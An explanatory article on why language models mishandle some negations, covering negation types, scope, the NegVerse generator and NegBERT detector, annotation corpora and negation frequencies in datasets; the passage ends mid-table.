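# Why language models miss some negations: prefixes, separate negative words and the limits of training coverage

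## Forms of negation and how language models are trained

Speakers use negation to deny a statement or say that something is absent. Every human language has it, and English has several forms. A speaker can add "not" to the verb, use a negative word such as "never", attach a prefix such as "un-", or choose a word such as "lack", whose meaning is already negative. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce words, handle some of these forms better than others. One common explanation is that their training text contains too few examples of some forms, in too few contexts.

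The sentence "They remained loyal", written about the members of a political party, means that the members were loyal before and stayed loyal. English can negate it in at least six ways, each with a different meaning.

- "They didn't remain loyal." The loyalty ended. What replaced it is open: the members may have turned against the party or merely lost interest.
- "They never remained loyal." The denial covers every occasion. Each time, the loyalty ran out.
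- "None of them remained loyal." The denial covers every member, so a single loyal member makes the sentence false.
- "They remained disloyal." This affirms that a state lasted, and the state is the opposite one. The members were disloyal to begin with.
- "They lacked loyalty." Loyalty was absent. Whether it had ever been there, the sentence leaves open.
- "They remained indifferent." The members had a different attitude altogether. A reader infers that they were not loyal, though no word in the sentence means "not".

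In everyday use, "they didn't" and "none of them" are closer in meaning than the list suggests. Laurence Horn and Heinrich Wansing note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) that speakers usually take a negated plural to cover the whole group, so "The kids aren't sleeping" conveys that all of them are awake. "They didn't remain loyal" likewise suggests that all of them stopped being loyal, but only "none of them" states it outright.

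### Two ways of sorting negations

A negation cue is the word, phrase or affix that expresses the negation. In the sentences above, the cues are "n't", "never", "none of", "dis-" and "lacked". "Indifferent" is a harder case because it begins with "in-", which is often a negative prefix, but the word no longer means "not different".

Grammarians sort negation cues by where they attach. Verbal negation attaches "not" or "n't" to the verb, as in "didn't remain". Non-verbal negation uses a separate negative word elsewhere, such as "never", "none of", "nothing" or "without". Affixal negation adds a negative prefix or suffix to a word, as in "disloyal" or "careless".

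Sources differ on whether affixal negation is a class of its own. The standard reference, the *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (Huddleston and Pullum, 2002), classifies a negation as verbal if its marker belongs with the verb and non-verbal otherwise, so "disloyal" counts as non-verbal, together with "never" and "nothing". *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) adopts this scheme for testing language models. However, machine-learning researchers tend to set affixes apart. *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki, 2024) lists verbal, non-verbal and affixal forms side by side. *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025) classifies negations by two separate criteria, whether the negation is in an affix or a word of its own and whether it targets the verb or something else. Setting affixes apart makes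 sense for the study of models, because "never" is a separate word in the text, while "dis-" is part of a longer word. In this narrower sense, non-verbal negation covers only separate negative words.

The Cambridge Grammar also distinguishes cues by what else they do in the sentence. "Not" is analytic because it only negates, while "nothing" is synthetic because it also serves as a subject or object.

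A newer classification, in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026), divides 214 cues by length into affixal, single-word and multi-word cues. Tan and Blanco check each cue against an existing list of affixal negations and, if it is not on the list, count its words. Where two cues overlap, they take the longer one, so "John no longer enjoys city life" contains the multi-word cue "no longer" rather than the single-word cue "no". They need the list because spelling doesn't reliably identify affixal negations. "Atypical" is an affixal negation, but "absence" begins with the same letter and counts as a single-word cue, and "attention" is not a negation.

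The table shows how the two classifications overlap. The columns are Tan and Blanco's classes, with the number of distinct cues in each. The rows are the grammatical forms, plus one for words and phrases that only imply a negative.

| | Affixal (167 cues) | Single-word (36 cues) | Multi-word (11 cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | | not | |
| Non-verbal | | never, without, few | no longer |
| Affixal | unable, careless, impossible | | |
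| Implied by the meaning | | forbid, deny, absence | rather than, be deprived of |

Only the affixal class is the same in both sortings. The single-word column includes "not", "never" and "forbid", which differ in grammar and in how explicitly they negate. A single score for this group therefore cannot show whether a model handles "not" correctly but fails on "without", or the reverse.

Tan and Blanco's list of affixal cues follows a definition by the linguist Shrikant Joshi (2012), who separates direct from indirect affixal negation. In direct negation the affix itself means "not", as in "unhappy" or "impossible". In indirect negation the affix has another meaning that implies the negative. "Mis-" means "wrongly", so a child who misbehaves does not behave well. "Under-" means "too little", so an underfed animal has not had enough to eat. A search for the prefixes "un-", "in-" and "dis-"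 will miss such words.

### Scope

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence that it applies to. In "He doesn't speak English fluently", the negation applies to the whole clause. In "He speaks English, but not fluently", it applies only to the adverb "fluently", and the sentence still means that he speaks English. Linguists call these clausal and sub-clausal negation.

Sub-clausal negation can leave a sentence with a positive meaning. Truong and colleagues give the example "They saw not one but three dolphins", where "not" applies only to "one" and they did see dolphins. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", the woman did feel betrayed. "They were friends in no time" means that they quickly became friends. Small words can also change the scope of the negation. "Not even Ed approved of the plan" means that Ed did not approve, while "Not only Ed approved of the plan"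 means that he and others did.

English sometimes marks the scope of a negation by word order alone. Horn and Wansing compare "With no job will I be happy" with "With no job I will be happy". In the first, the negation covers the whole clause, so no job could make the speaker happy. In the second, it covers only "no job", so the speaker expects to be happy without a job. Other sentences are ambiguous. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or that some people stayed.

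The form of a negation cue does not determine its scope. Non-verbal negation often covers a whole clause, as in "None of them remained loyal". Verbal negation can apply to only part of a sentence whose main statement is affirmative, which So and colleagues call local negation. In one of their examples, "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor", "not" negates a verb, but the man is still said to be the speaker's neighbour. An affix usually negates only its own word, so "They remained disloyal" is still an affirmative statement.

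Sentences with several clauses need more care. So and colleagues define the negation of a whole sentence step by step, by rules from elementary logic, where P and Q stand for statements:

- not (P and Q) = (not P) or (not Q)
- not (P or Q) = (not P) and (not Q)
- not (if P, then Q) = P and (not Q)

They apply the rules repeatedly until only simple statements remain, then negate the main verb of each statement that still has a "not" in front of it. For example, by the first rule, the negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is "He did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting", which is true if he failed to do at least one of the two. A careless writer might instead write "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting". That sentence contains a "not", but it negates only the second clause and still asserts that he submitted the report, which the correct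 negation leaves open.

### Contradictory and contrary

Two statements are contradictory if exactly one of them must be true. They are contrary if they cannot both be true but can both be false.

For "Chris is happy" and "Chris is unhappy" the answer is yes. Chris may be in a neutral mood, neither happy nor strictly unhappy, so the two are contraries. "Chris is happy" and "Chris is not happy" cannot both be false, because the neutral mood now counts as "not happy". They are contradictories. "Alive" and "dead" are contradictory too, at least for anything capable of being either, although neither word contains "not" or a negative prefix. (Fiction supplies the exception, "undead".)

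If Chris is unhappy, then Chris is not happy, but Chris can be not happy without being unhappy. A statement can have many contraries but, in effect, only one contradictory, because any two ways of phrasing the contradictory are true in the same circumstances. For example, "They remained disloyal" and "They remained indifferent" are both contraries of "They remained loyal", though they describe quite different people. Even "None of them remained loyal" is a contrary if "they" means all the members, because both sentences are false when half the members remain loyal and half do not.

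Negative affixes can form either contradictories or contraries. The Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, whom Horn and Wansing quote, observed in 1917 that "unworthy" amounts to "not worthy", while "unwise" is stronger than "not wise" and close to "foolish". "Unlikely" and "inadvisable" have only the stronger, contrary reading. These prefixes tend to attach to the positive word of a pair, so speakers say "unhappy" and "unkind" but hardly ever "unsad" or "uncruel".

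People often say "not happy" out of politeness when they mean "rather unhappy", so the ordinary text that language models learn from contains many uses of "not happy" where the writer meant "unhappy". "Not sad", however, seldom means "rather happy". Two negatives also need not cancel out, since someone who is "not unhappy" may still not be happy.

So and colleagues build their test around this distinction. They count replacing "alive" with "dead" as negating the whole sentence, because it reverses the truth value, but they don't count replacing "happy" with "unhappy". Their table of negation types, however, gives "She is unhappy" as the example of negation by affix. The two are compatible because the table classifies negation by form and the test by logic, but the paper therefore uses "negation" in two senses.

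Machine learning uses "contradiction" even more loosely. Many tests of negation use natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Two sentences can therefore be labeled a contradiction even if both could be false. For example, "An individual was born in France" and "An individual was born in Italy" count as a contradiction, though they are only contraries and contain no negation. A model that labels "She is happy" and "She is unhappy" a contradiction is also correct, but its answer doesn't show that it can tell "unhappy" from "not happy".

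### How models learn from text

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one may be split into several. Depending on the program, "disloyal" might stay whole, be split into "dis" and "loyal", or be split somewhere that makes no grammatical sense. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and recalculates these lists in each layer, so that each list comes to reflect the words around its token.

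Research on negation covers two families of language model. Encoder-only models, the best known of which are BERT and RoBERTa, process a whole passage at once and turn it into numbers that another component can use to sort or search texts. Text-generating models, such as GPT, Llama and Qwen, continue a text one token at a time. Widely used chatbots belong to this second family.

Encoder-only and text-generating models both learn most of what they know in pre-training, a long first stage of training on a very large body of text. An encoder-only model practises filling in words that the training program has hidden, and a text-generating model practises predicting the next token. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Nobody teaches negation as a separate topic, so the model learns "never" or "un-" only to the extent that they help it predict words in its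 training text.

Training coverage is how much of a phenomenon the training data contain, and it has several components. A collection of text may contain many negations but few distinct cues, if most of them are "not". It may also contain many examples of a cue but only in one kind of sentence, which gives the cue little context diversity. Anyone who claims that a model fails for lack of coverage has to specify which component is missing.

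After pre-training, developers can train a model further. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples with correct answers, usually for one task, such as natural language inference. Further pre-training uses unlabelled text, sometimes with a new training task. Tan and Blanco, for example, have models predict from one sentence whether the next will contain a negation. An off-the-shelf model is one that experimenters use as released, without further training.

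Text-generating models can also attempt a task from a prompt, the text that the user types in, without any change to the network. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes a handful of worked examples. Experimenters often use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. For example, they may ask a model to complete "A bird can" and then "A bird cannot". If the model gives the same word both times, the "not" has made no difference to its answer.

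Scores from fine-tuned and prompted models are hard to compare because a fine-tuned model has already been trained on the kind of question in the test. When Tan and Blanco fine-tuned encoder-only models on the training portions of two negation tests, accuracy on several parts of those tests rose above 99 percent, which was too high to distinguish the models. They then fine-tuned on a general set of inference examples instead and kept the negation tests for evaluation.

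## The NegVerse experiment and its negation detector

In 2024 Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki noticed that their software caught negations such as "never", "none of" and "didn't" but missed "lack of", and suggested that limited training data might be the reason. The remark appears in an appendix about NegVerse, their method for turning affirmative sentences into negated ones that other researchers can use as training data. NegVerse combines two language models from 2019. GPT-2 writes the sentences, and NegBERT, a detector built on the encoder-only model BERT, checks whether they contain a negation cue. These results come from small, early models, and current ones are far more capable.

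### How NegVerse writes a negation

NegVerse first decides where in the sentence a negation could go. A parser labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role, and six rules then pick words to replace with a blank:

- **Verbs and auxiliaries.** A blank at "was" in "She was eating an apple" leaves room for "was not".
- **Determiners, together with the next word.** "The man" can become "no one".
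- **Subjects and objects.** "They will attend the meeting" can become "None of them will attend the meeting", and "She found the key" can become "She found nothing".
- **Adverbs.** "Everywhere" can become "nowhere", and "enthusiastically" can become "unenthusiastically".
- **Adjectives.** "Useful" can become "useless" or "not useful".
- **Prepositions.** "She will meet us at the restaurant" can become "She will meet us nowhere".

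The blank can cover the chosen word alone or the word and everything that depends on it grammatically. The preposition rule applies only in the wider setting, where a blank at the main verb covers the whole sentence because every other word depends on the verb.

GPT-2 then receives the original sentence, a code for negation, and the version with blanks, and fills in the blanks. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki used prompt tuning, which leaves the network frozen and learns only some extra numbers to put in front of every prompt. These numbers form 24 "virtual tokens" of 768 values each, which makes 18,432 trainable values out of 124,458,240, or about 0.015 percent. That is enough to steer GPT-2 towards writing negations, but nearly everything it has learned about English words, including which of them take "dis-", comes from its pre-training.

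The tuning set has 362 examples from three sources. SST-2, a collection of film reviews, supplied 59 affixal negations. Since these sentences already contained a negation, Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki made the affirmative version of each by rule, using a dictionary to remove "un-" or "-less". The procedure was imperfect, since their illustration puts the prefix in the wrong sentence of the pair, with "unforgettable" in the "original" and "forgettable" in the "negated" version.

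Another 130 affixal examples came from Llama 2. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki gave it one pair of sentences, with "unattainable" and "attainable", and asked for similar pairs with other words. They then removed the bad pairs by hand. In one rejected pair, a new employee "quickly connected with his colleagues" in the first sentence and "struggled to connect" in the second, which is negative in effect but has no affix.

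The remaining 173 examples, which the paper labels non-verbal, came from the test by Truong and colleagues. The label is a little misleading because seven of the nine constructions that Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki list for this source use "not", as in "not quite right" or "not on Friday but on Saturday". The other two consist of different negative words, such as "no" and "rarely".

Affixal negation makes up 189 of the 362 examples, or 52 percent. Verbal negation has no category of its own, but the other 173 examples may include a few cases, since Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki describe the source of those examples as mostly non-verbal.

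GPT-2 also produces some nonsense, so the program filters its output. It converts the sentences to lower case, strips final punctuation and deletes duplicates. It then discards sentences whose Levenshtein distance from the original is too large. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. NegBERT keeps the sentences in which it detects a negation cue, and the program draws a random sample from those.

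Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki compared NegVerse with Polyjuice, an earlier program for rewriting sentences. NegVerse stayed closer to the original sentences. On one set of inference sentences, it changed 20 percent of the wording on average, compared with 27 percent for Polyjuice. But its outputs were also more alike than Polyjuice's on all five datasets, which is a drawback for a method meant to produce diverse negations. The comparison measured closeness, variety and fluency, but did not test whether a model trained on the new sentences understands negation better.

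### The "loyal to their cause" example

The remark about missed cues is based mainly on one sentence, "They remained loyal to their cause despite the challenges". GPT-2 wrote 14 distinct versions of it, including one identical to the original. The table shows how the filter handled each one. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives each version's effect on the original statement.

| Wording | Kept? | Does it deny that they remained loyal? |
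|---|---|---|
| They never remained loyal | yes | yes |
| None of them remained loyal | yes | yes |
| They didn't remain loyal; They did not remain loyal | yes | yes |
| They weren't loyal | yes | yes |
| They remained not loyal | yes | yes, though awkwardly |
| They remained indifferent | yes | only by implication |
| They remained dispirited | yes | no, since loyal people can be dispirited |
| Not remained loyal | yes | ungrammatical |
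| Not as long as they remained loyal | yes | an unfinished sentence |
| They remained loyal, despite lack of challenges | no | no |
| They remained loyal, despite lack of adversity | no | no |
| They remained loyal, despite their struggles | no | no |
| They remained loyal, despite the challenges | no | no |

Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki identify "lack of" as a cue that the detector failed to find, so the random sample was not the reason the filter dropped it. The edit distance doesn't explain it either. Turning "despite the challenges" into "despite lack of challenges" takes one substitution and one insertion. The paper's formula divides the distance by the length of the longer sentence, which here has ten words. If measured in words, the result is 2/10 = 0.2, below the filter's limit of 0.5.

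This was a mistake in cue detection, but it did no harm for NegVerse's purpose, because the negation in "despite lack of challenges" applies to the challenges and the members are as loyal as before. "They lacked loyalty" would have been a better test, but GPT-2 did not generate it. The filter's more serious errors were the sentences it wrongly kept. Two are not proper English, and one, with "dispirited", does not deny loyalty. NegBERT looks for a cue anywhere in the sentence but does not check whether the cue negates the original statement. For example, GPT-2 turned "Everybody loves the coffee in London" into "Nobody hates the coffee in London", which contains a cue but is close to the original in meaning.

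None of the outputs contains "disloyal", the obvious affixal negation of "loyal". GPT-2 could have produced it, since it replaced "loyal" with "indifferent", "dispirited" and "not loyal". It did use prefixes elsewhere: for "The design makes the new car highly desirable", it wrote "undesirable", which NegBERT accepted.

### Which model lacked which training data?

Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki give two explanations for these results. In the appendix text, they say the behaviour "may stem from the model's limited training data on affixal negations" and from too little exposure to diverse contexts. In the table caption, they attribute the results to NegBERT, which they say fails to detect affixes and multi-word cues correctly.

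The two accounts concern different models. GPT-2 wrote "lack of", but NegBERT missed it. GPT-2 did not write "disloyal", so NegBERT never received it. "Training data" is also ambiguous, since it could mean GPT-2's pre-training text, the 362 tuning examples, or the much smaller collection of annotated sentences used to train NegBERT to find cues.

The explanation fits the results poorly if it means the tuning examples. Affixal negation was the largest category, yet "disloyal" did not appear, while "didn't remain" and "weren't loyal" came out well even though verbal negation had no category. GPT-2 had presumably learned "didn't" in pre-training and needed only a little tuning to use it. Context diversity in the tuning set may still matter, because 189 examples cannot show many words in many settings, but the paper has no comparison that tests this.

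The caption doesn't match the example very well either, because it mentions affixes but the filter dropped no word with a negative prefix from this list. Both doubtful words that it accepted, "indifferent" and "dispirited", begin with letters that often form a negative prefix ("in-" and "dis-"). This suggests but doesn't prove that NegBERT reacted partly to spelling. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki count the two words as successes because they are still relevant to expressing negation. Whether a word is relevant in this way is a question of meaning that also arises for other near-antonyms.

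A few more sentences could have tested the spelling explanation. "They remained intent on their cause" contains "in-" but no negation, and "They remained hostile to their cause" is unfavourable without a negative prefix. If NegBERT marked "intent" as a negation but not "hostile", spelling would be the more likely explanation. To test the coverage explanation, the experimenters would have had to add affixal examples, or examples in new contexts, to the training data and run the same sentences again. They ran neither test. Tan and Blanco have since compared further pre-training on different types of cue, and affixal cues helped most.

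Some of GPT-2's failures had little to do with the form of negation. When the blank covered the whole sentence, GPT-2 turned "The cat napped peacefully" into "The cat did not nap peacefully". But given "Technology allows us to connect with people across the globe instantly", it repeated the sentence or changed a few words, and never negated it. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki found that results worsened with sentence length. GPT-2 could also start repeating itself when the blank came at the end of a sentence. So if a model fails to produce "disloyal" in a long sentence, the sentence may be part of the problem as well as the prefix.

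### Perplexity and the uncomfortable sweater

Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki have one more piece of evidence that affixal negation was rare in GPT-2's training text. It depends on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A lower value means that the text was easier to predict.

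GPT-2 gives "Her sweater is uncomfortable and pretty" a perplexity of about 857, compared with about 407 for "Her sweater is not comfortable and pretty". Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki suggest that GPT-2's training data may have contained fewer affixal negations, making "uncomfortable" harder to predict, especially next to a compliment such as "pretty".

However, perplexity is an average per token, and the version with "not" is one word longer. Suppose that each word counts as one token. The probability of a whole sentence is then one divided by the perplexity multiplied by itself once for every word:

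- with "uncomfortable": 1 in 857⁶, or about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷
- with "not comfortable": 1 in 407⁷, or about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁸

On this assumption, GPT-2 rated the whole sentence with "uncomfortable" between four and five times as probable as the one with "not comfortable". The second sentence still has the lower perplexity because perplexity is averaged over words, and that sentence has one more. The result would change if GPT-2's tokenizer split "uncomfortable" in two, which is another reason not to infer word frequency from such a figure.

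The wording is also a problem. Most people would write "uncomfortable but pretty", so some of the surprise may come from "and". Readers can also take "not" in "not comfortable and pretty" to cover both adjectives, which leaves no praise for the sweater in the sentence.

Other examples in the same paper show that many things affect perplexity. "She spent the day wearing no sweater" scores 596, although "no" is a common word. "The cat did not slept peacefully in the sun" scores 382, but the same mistake with "didn't" scores 178. The lowest score, 3.5, is for an output that degenerates into repeated symbols. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki warn against relying on perplexity alone. They also had a separate model grade the sentences for fluency, and it gave "uncomfortable" the higher score, 0.83 to 0.76. Counting how often "uncomfortable" appears in training text is a better way to find out whether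 it is rare there.

### How NegBERT finds a cue

Khandelwal and Sawant (2019), in *NegBERT*, adapted BERT to two tasks, finding negation cues and then finding their scope. NegVerse uses only the first. Khandelwal and Sawant added a classification layer to a version of BERT with 110 million parameters and fine-tuned it on sentences in which people had marked the cues. The model gives each word one of four labels:

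- an affixal cue, such as "impolite"
- an ordinary cue, such as "not"
- part of a multi-word cue, such as "neither" and "nor"
- not a cue

BERT's tokenizer may split "impolite" into "im" and "polite". During training, both pieces get the whole word's label. After training, the program averages the pieces' predicted probabilities and chooses the most likely label. If "im" has a 0.9 probability of being an affixal cue rather than not a cue, and "polite" has a 0.3 probability, the average is 0.6 and the program labels the word an affixal cue. A piece that looks strongly negative can therefore decide the label of the whole word. This could have happened with "dispirited", if the tokenizer split it after the prefix.

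Khandelwal and Sawant trained separate versions of NegBERT on different corpora, which are collections of text for research. One corpus contains stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, and another, SFU, contains online reviews. They treated the biomedical abstracts and full papers in a third corpus, BioScope, as two separate training sets.

The table below gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the cues marked by the detector that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of all true cues that it finds. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100. Rows show the training corpus and columns show the test corpus.

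| Trained on | Conan Doyle | BioScope abstracts | BioScope papers | SFU reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conan Doyle | 92.9 | 76.7 | 73.2 | 36.9 |
| BioScope abstracts | 73.6 | 95.7 | 92.4 | 17.4 |
| BioScope papers | 69.6 | 92.4 | 90.2 | 59.2 |
| SFU reviews | 70.5 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 87.1 |

NegBERT does well on text like that in its training set. Its score of 92.9 on Conan Doyle is about as good as the agreement between two human annotators of that corpus. When the training and test corpora differ, the scores fall, often by 20 points or more. Khandelwal and Sawant attribute this to small datasets that represent negation in different ways. They say scores on the reviews are especially low because the annotation differs and the reviews contain cues that the other corpora lack.

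Cues missing from the training data cannot fully explain the F1 of 17.4. "Not" and "no" alone account for 55 percent of the cues in the reviews. A detector that found all of those cues and marked nothing else would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.55, for an F1 of 71. The version trained on abstracts must therefore have missed many instances of the most common cues or marked many words that the annotators had not. A mismatch in how the corpora present or label words seems a more likely cause than a failure to learn "not".

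All these scores combine every kind of cue, so we cannot tell from the 92.9 on Conan Doyle how well NegBERT finds affixes. For the comparisons between corpora, Khandelwal and Sawant merged the labels for affixal and ordinary cues because BioScope and the SFU reviews have no labels for affixes.

On BioScope abstracts, an older system that relied largely on a list of cue words scored 98.7 for cue detection, three points higher than NegBERT. Khandelwal and Sawant think that a large model needs more examples than these corpora provide, while a list works well on a small dataset. This is also an argument about coverage, but it concerns the number of labeled examples rather than how often a word occurs in ordinary text.

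### What the annotators left unmarked

A detector learns what counts as a negation from the annotations in its training corpus. If the annotators left "lack" unmarked, each occurrence of the word trains the detector not to treat it as a cue.

**BioScope.** *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) defines negation as "the implication of the non-existence of something", which is broad enough to include words that imply a negative. Annotators marked the shortest expression that carries the negation. The whole corpus has more than 20,000 sentences and 3,114 negation cues.

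In *Descriptive analysis of negation cues in biomedical texts*, Morante examines the cues one by one and finds that "absence" and "lack", as both a noun and a verb, are always cues. In "lack of full inspiration", from a chest X-ray report, annotators marked only "lack" as the cue and "of full inspiration" as part of its scope. In BioScope, the cue is therefore the single word "lack", whereas Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki treat "lack of" as a multi-word cue. Morante's examples of the noun come from radiology reports, which NegBERT did not use, but her examples of the verb come from research abstracts, which it did use.

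BioScope does not annotate affixes separately. Its annotators sometimes marked "impossible", for instance when an infinitive followed it, but they marked the whole word, not just "im-".

The Conan Doyle corpus contains *The Hound of the Baskervilles* and *The Adventure of Wisteria Lodge*, with 1,160 cues in 4,423 sentences. In *ConanDoyle-neg*, Morante and Daelemans list the marking of affixes as one way the corpus differs from BioScope. The rules are in the guidelines by Morante, Schrauwen and Daelemans (2011), *Annotation of negation cues and their scope*.

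An affix counts as a cue if the word without it has the opposite meaning. In "that impassive colourless man", annotators mark "-less" because the man has no colour. They don't mark "im-" because "impassive" means "without emotion" rather than "not passive". For the same reason, they don't mark "disappear", or "unspoken" where it means understood without words. "Indifferent" also fails this test. "Dispirited" is harder to decide because a dispirited person is not spirited. The guidelines' list of negative affixes includes "im-", "in-", "ir-", "un-" and "-less", but not "dis-".

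The annotation rules do not count expressions of absence as negations. One annotator wanted to mark a passage in which a cry of pain had "blown all our fears to the winds", because the fears were gone. Morante and colleagues decided against it because they wanted explicit negations that can be paraphrased with "it is not the case that". Their list of cues contains one verb, "fail", and no "lack". The list comes from the stories and may not cover every possible cue, but the rule about absence makes it unlikely that an annotator would mark "despite lack of challenges".

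*A review corpus annotated for negation, speculation and their scope*, by Konstantinova, de Sousa and colleagues, adapts BioScope's guidelines to 400 SFU reviews of films, books, hotels and other products. Annotators marked 3,527 cues, only 53 of them distinct. They included grammatical negative words such as "not", "never" and "without", but left out affixes and words whose meaning implies a negative, such as "lack".

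| Training corpus | Are affixes marked? | Is "lack" marked? |
|---|---|---|
| BioScope | no, apart from a few whole words | yes |
| Conan Doyle | yes, if the rest of the word has the opposite meaning | probably not |
| SFU reviews | no | no |

No corpus in the table trains a detector to find both "disloyal" and "lack of". Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki do not say which version of NegBERT they used, but the best guess from their results is the one trained on the Conan Doyle corpus. Their filter accepted "undesirable", in which the prefix is the only cue. The Conan Doyle corpus marks the affix in many similar words, whereas a version trained on BioScope or on the reviews would have been unlikely to accept "undesirable". The Conan Doyle version would also be likely to miss "lack of".

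If this explanation is right, more text of the same kind would not have helped NegBERT find "lack of". Another hundred stories annotated by the same rules would only have added more unmarked instances of "lack", so the detector needed a different definition of negation. The detector also accepted "indifferent" as a negation, though the annotators would have left it unmarked. By contrast, that mistake might well have been corrected by more examples of words like "impassive", which begin like a negation but do not count as one.

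### Finding a cue and acting on it

NegBERT's scores date from 2019. Studies from 2026 show that text-generating models still have trouble with negation, but they test whether a model's answer changes as it should, not whether the model can identify the negation cue. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer with and without a negation in 37 to 71 percent of cases. For example, a model may still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

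Such a model may still have processed the "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found components in models with downloadable weights that process negation correctly even though the models often answer wrongly. Later layers favour simple shortcuts, and accuracy improved greatly when the researchers switched off the parts responsible. A current model might therefore label negation cues well and still give the wrong answer to a question that contains one.

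## How often each form occurs in text and test sets

Three datasets that draw on Wikipedia differ widely in the three components of training coverage: the number of negated examples, the number of distinct cues and the variety of contexts.

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, collected sentences in which "not", "n't" or "never" modifies the main verb. Tan and Blanco's NegCue corpus, built around their 214 cues, also includes prefixes, suffixes and phrases. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, chose passages with a wide range of cues and had crowd workers write questions about what the negated statements imply. The workers also edited the passages by paraphrasing the negated statement, changing the scope of the negation, or removing the negation.

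| Dataset | Negated examples | Distinct cues | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and Blanco's sentences | about 3.2 million sentences | 3 | statements with the cue on the main verb |
| NegCue, training portion | about 837,000 sentences | 214 | statements with the cue in any position |
| CondaQA | 14,182 question-answer pairs, from 1,289 passages | over 200 | original passages and edited versions |

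The first collection has almost four times as many negated sentences as NegCue, but the researchers chose none of them for "without" or "unable". CondaQA is far smaller than either, though its contexts are usefully more varied because a model has to answer the same question about several versions of a passage. The answer can change with the scope of the negation.

### The share of sentences with a negation

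*An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020) used a cue detector on several large collections of English and on three inference benchmarks, which are standard datasets for training and testing models. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) did the same for eight other benchmarks. The table gives some of their percentages. The last column multiplies each percentage by the number of sentences in the collection.

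| Collection | Sentences with a negation | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Written conversations | 29.9% | 153,000 |
| Film reviews | 29.0% | 179,000 |
| Books | 28.5% | 515,000 |
| Spoken conversations | 27.4% | 148,000 |
| Book reviews | 22.6% | 1,097,000 |
| OntoNotes, a mixed collection | 17.1% | 11,000 |
| Wikipedia | 8.7% | 238,000 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 26.2% | 210 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 22.6% | 200,000 |
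| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 14.5% | 1,800 |
| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 8.7% | 20,000 |
| RTE (inference) | 7.2% | 1,200 |
| SNLI (inference) | 1.2% | 13,500 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 0.8% | 8 |

Researchers often say that 23 to 30 percent of English sentences contain a negation. That range covers the reviews, conversations and books, but not OntoNotes or Wikipedia. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki mistakenly include Wikipedia. They also report 8.7 percent for "some" inference benchmarks, but among the benchmarks in these two studies, only QNLI has that figure.

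The percentages for SNLI and COPA are almost equal, but SNLI has about 13,500 negated sentences and COPA has eight. SNLI has few for its size because its premises are picture captions, which usually describe what is in the picture. MultiNLI, which draws on ten genres, contains about as much negation as ordinary English, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain why a model trained on MultiNLI fails on negation.

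### What counts as a negation

These percentages depend on what counts as a negation cue. Hossain and colleagues trained their detectors on the Conan Doyle stories, in which annotators marked affixes as cues, so "impossible" and "careless" count as negations along with "not". Counting only separate negative words would give lower percentages.

The 2020 detector reached an F1 score of 92.4 on Conan Doyle stories that it had not seen in training. Its accuracy on other text is less certain, because NegBERT, which was also trained on Conan Doyle stories, did far worse on reviews. The table's figures for reviews could therefore be less accurate than the detector's F1 score suggests.

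A simple search for negative words has the opposite problem of also finding words that negate nothing. Morante and Daelemans left "no doubt", "could not help" and "nothing but" unmarked. In "He would talk of nothing but art", for instance, the man does talk of art. Tan and Blanco found their cues by keyword search, so NegCue probably contains some phrases of this kind, although they removed unsuitable keywords. They took part of their list from the cue labels in CondaQA, which include "could" and "loss", and a search for "could" would have returned a great many sentences without negation.

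Verbs that imply a negative are another source of variation. Liu, Fancellu and Webber (2018) revised the annotation of four Conan Doyle stories for *NegPar* and found that the annotators had marked verbs such as "refuse" and "fail" inconsistently. They left such verbs unmarked in the Chinese translation, yet 28.8 percent of its sentences contained a negation, compared with 22.2 percent in English. The stories are the same, so the frequency of negation also depends on how a language usually expresses an idea.

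### Common and rare cues

NegCue has an equal number of examples for affixal, single-word and multi-word cues. Within each type, the cues follow their frequencies in Wikipedia. The training portion has 557,742 examples per type, and half of them (278,871) contain a negation. "Not" makes up 41.81 percent of the single-word type, so it occurs in about 0.4181 × 278,871 ≈ 116,600 sentences. The other counts below are calculated the same way.

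| | Affixal | Single-word | Multi-word |
|---|---|---|---|
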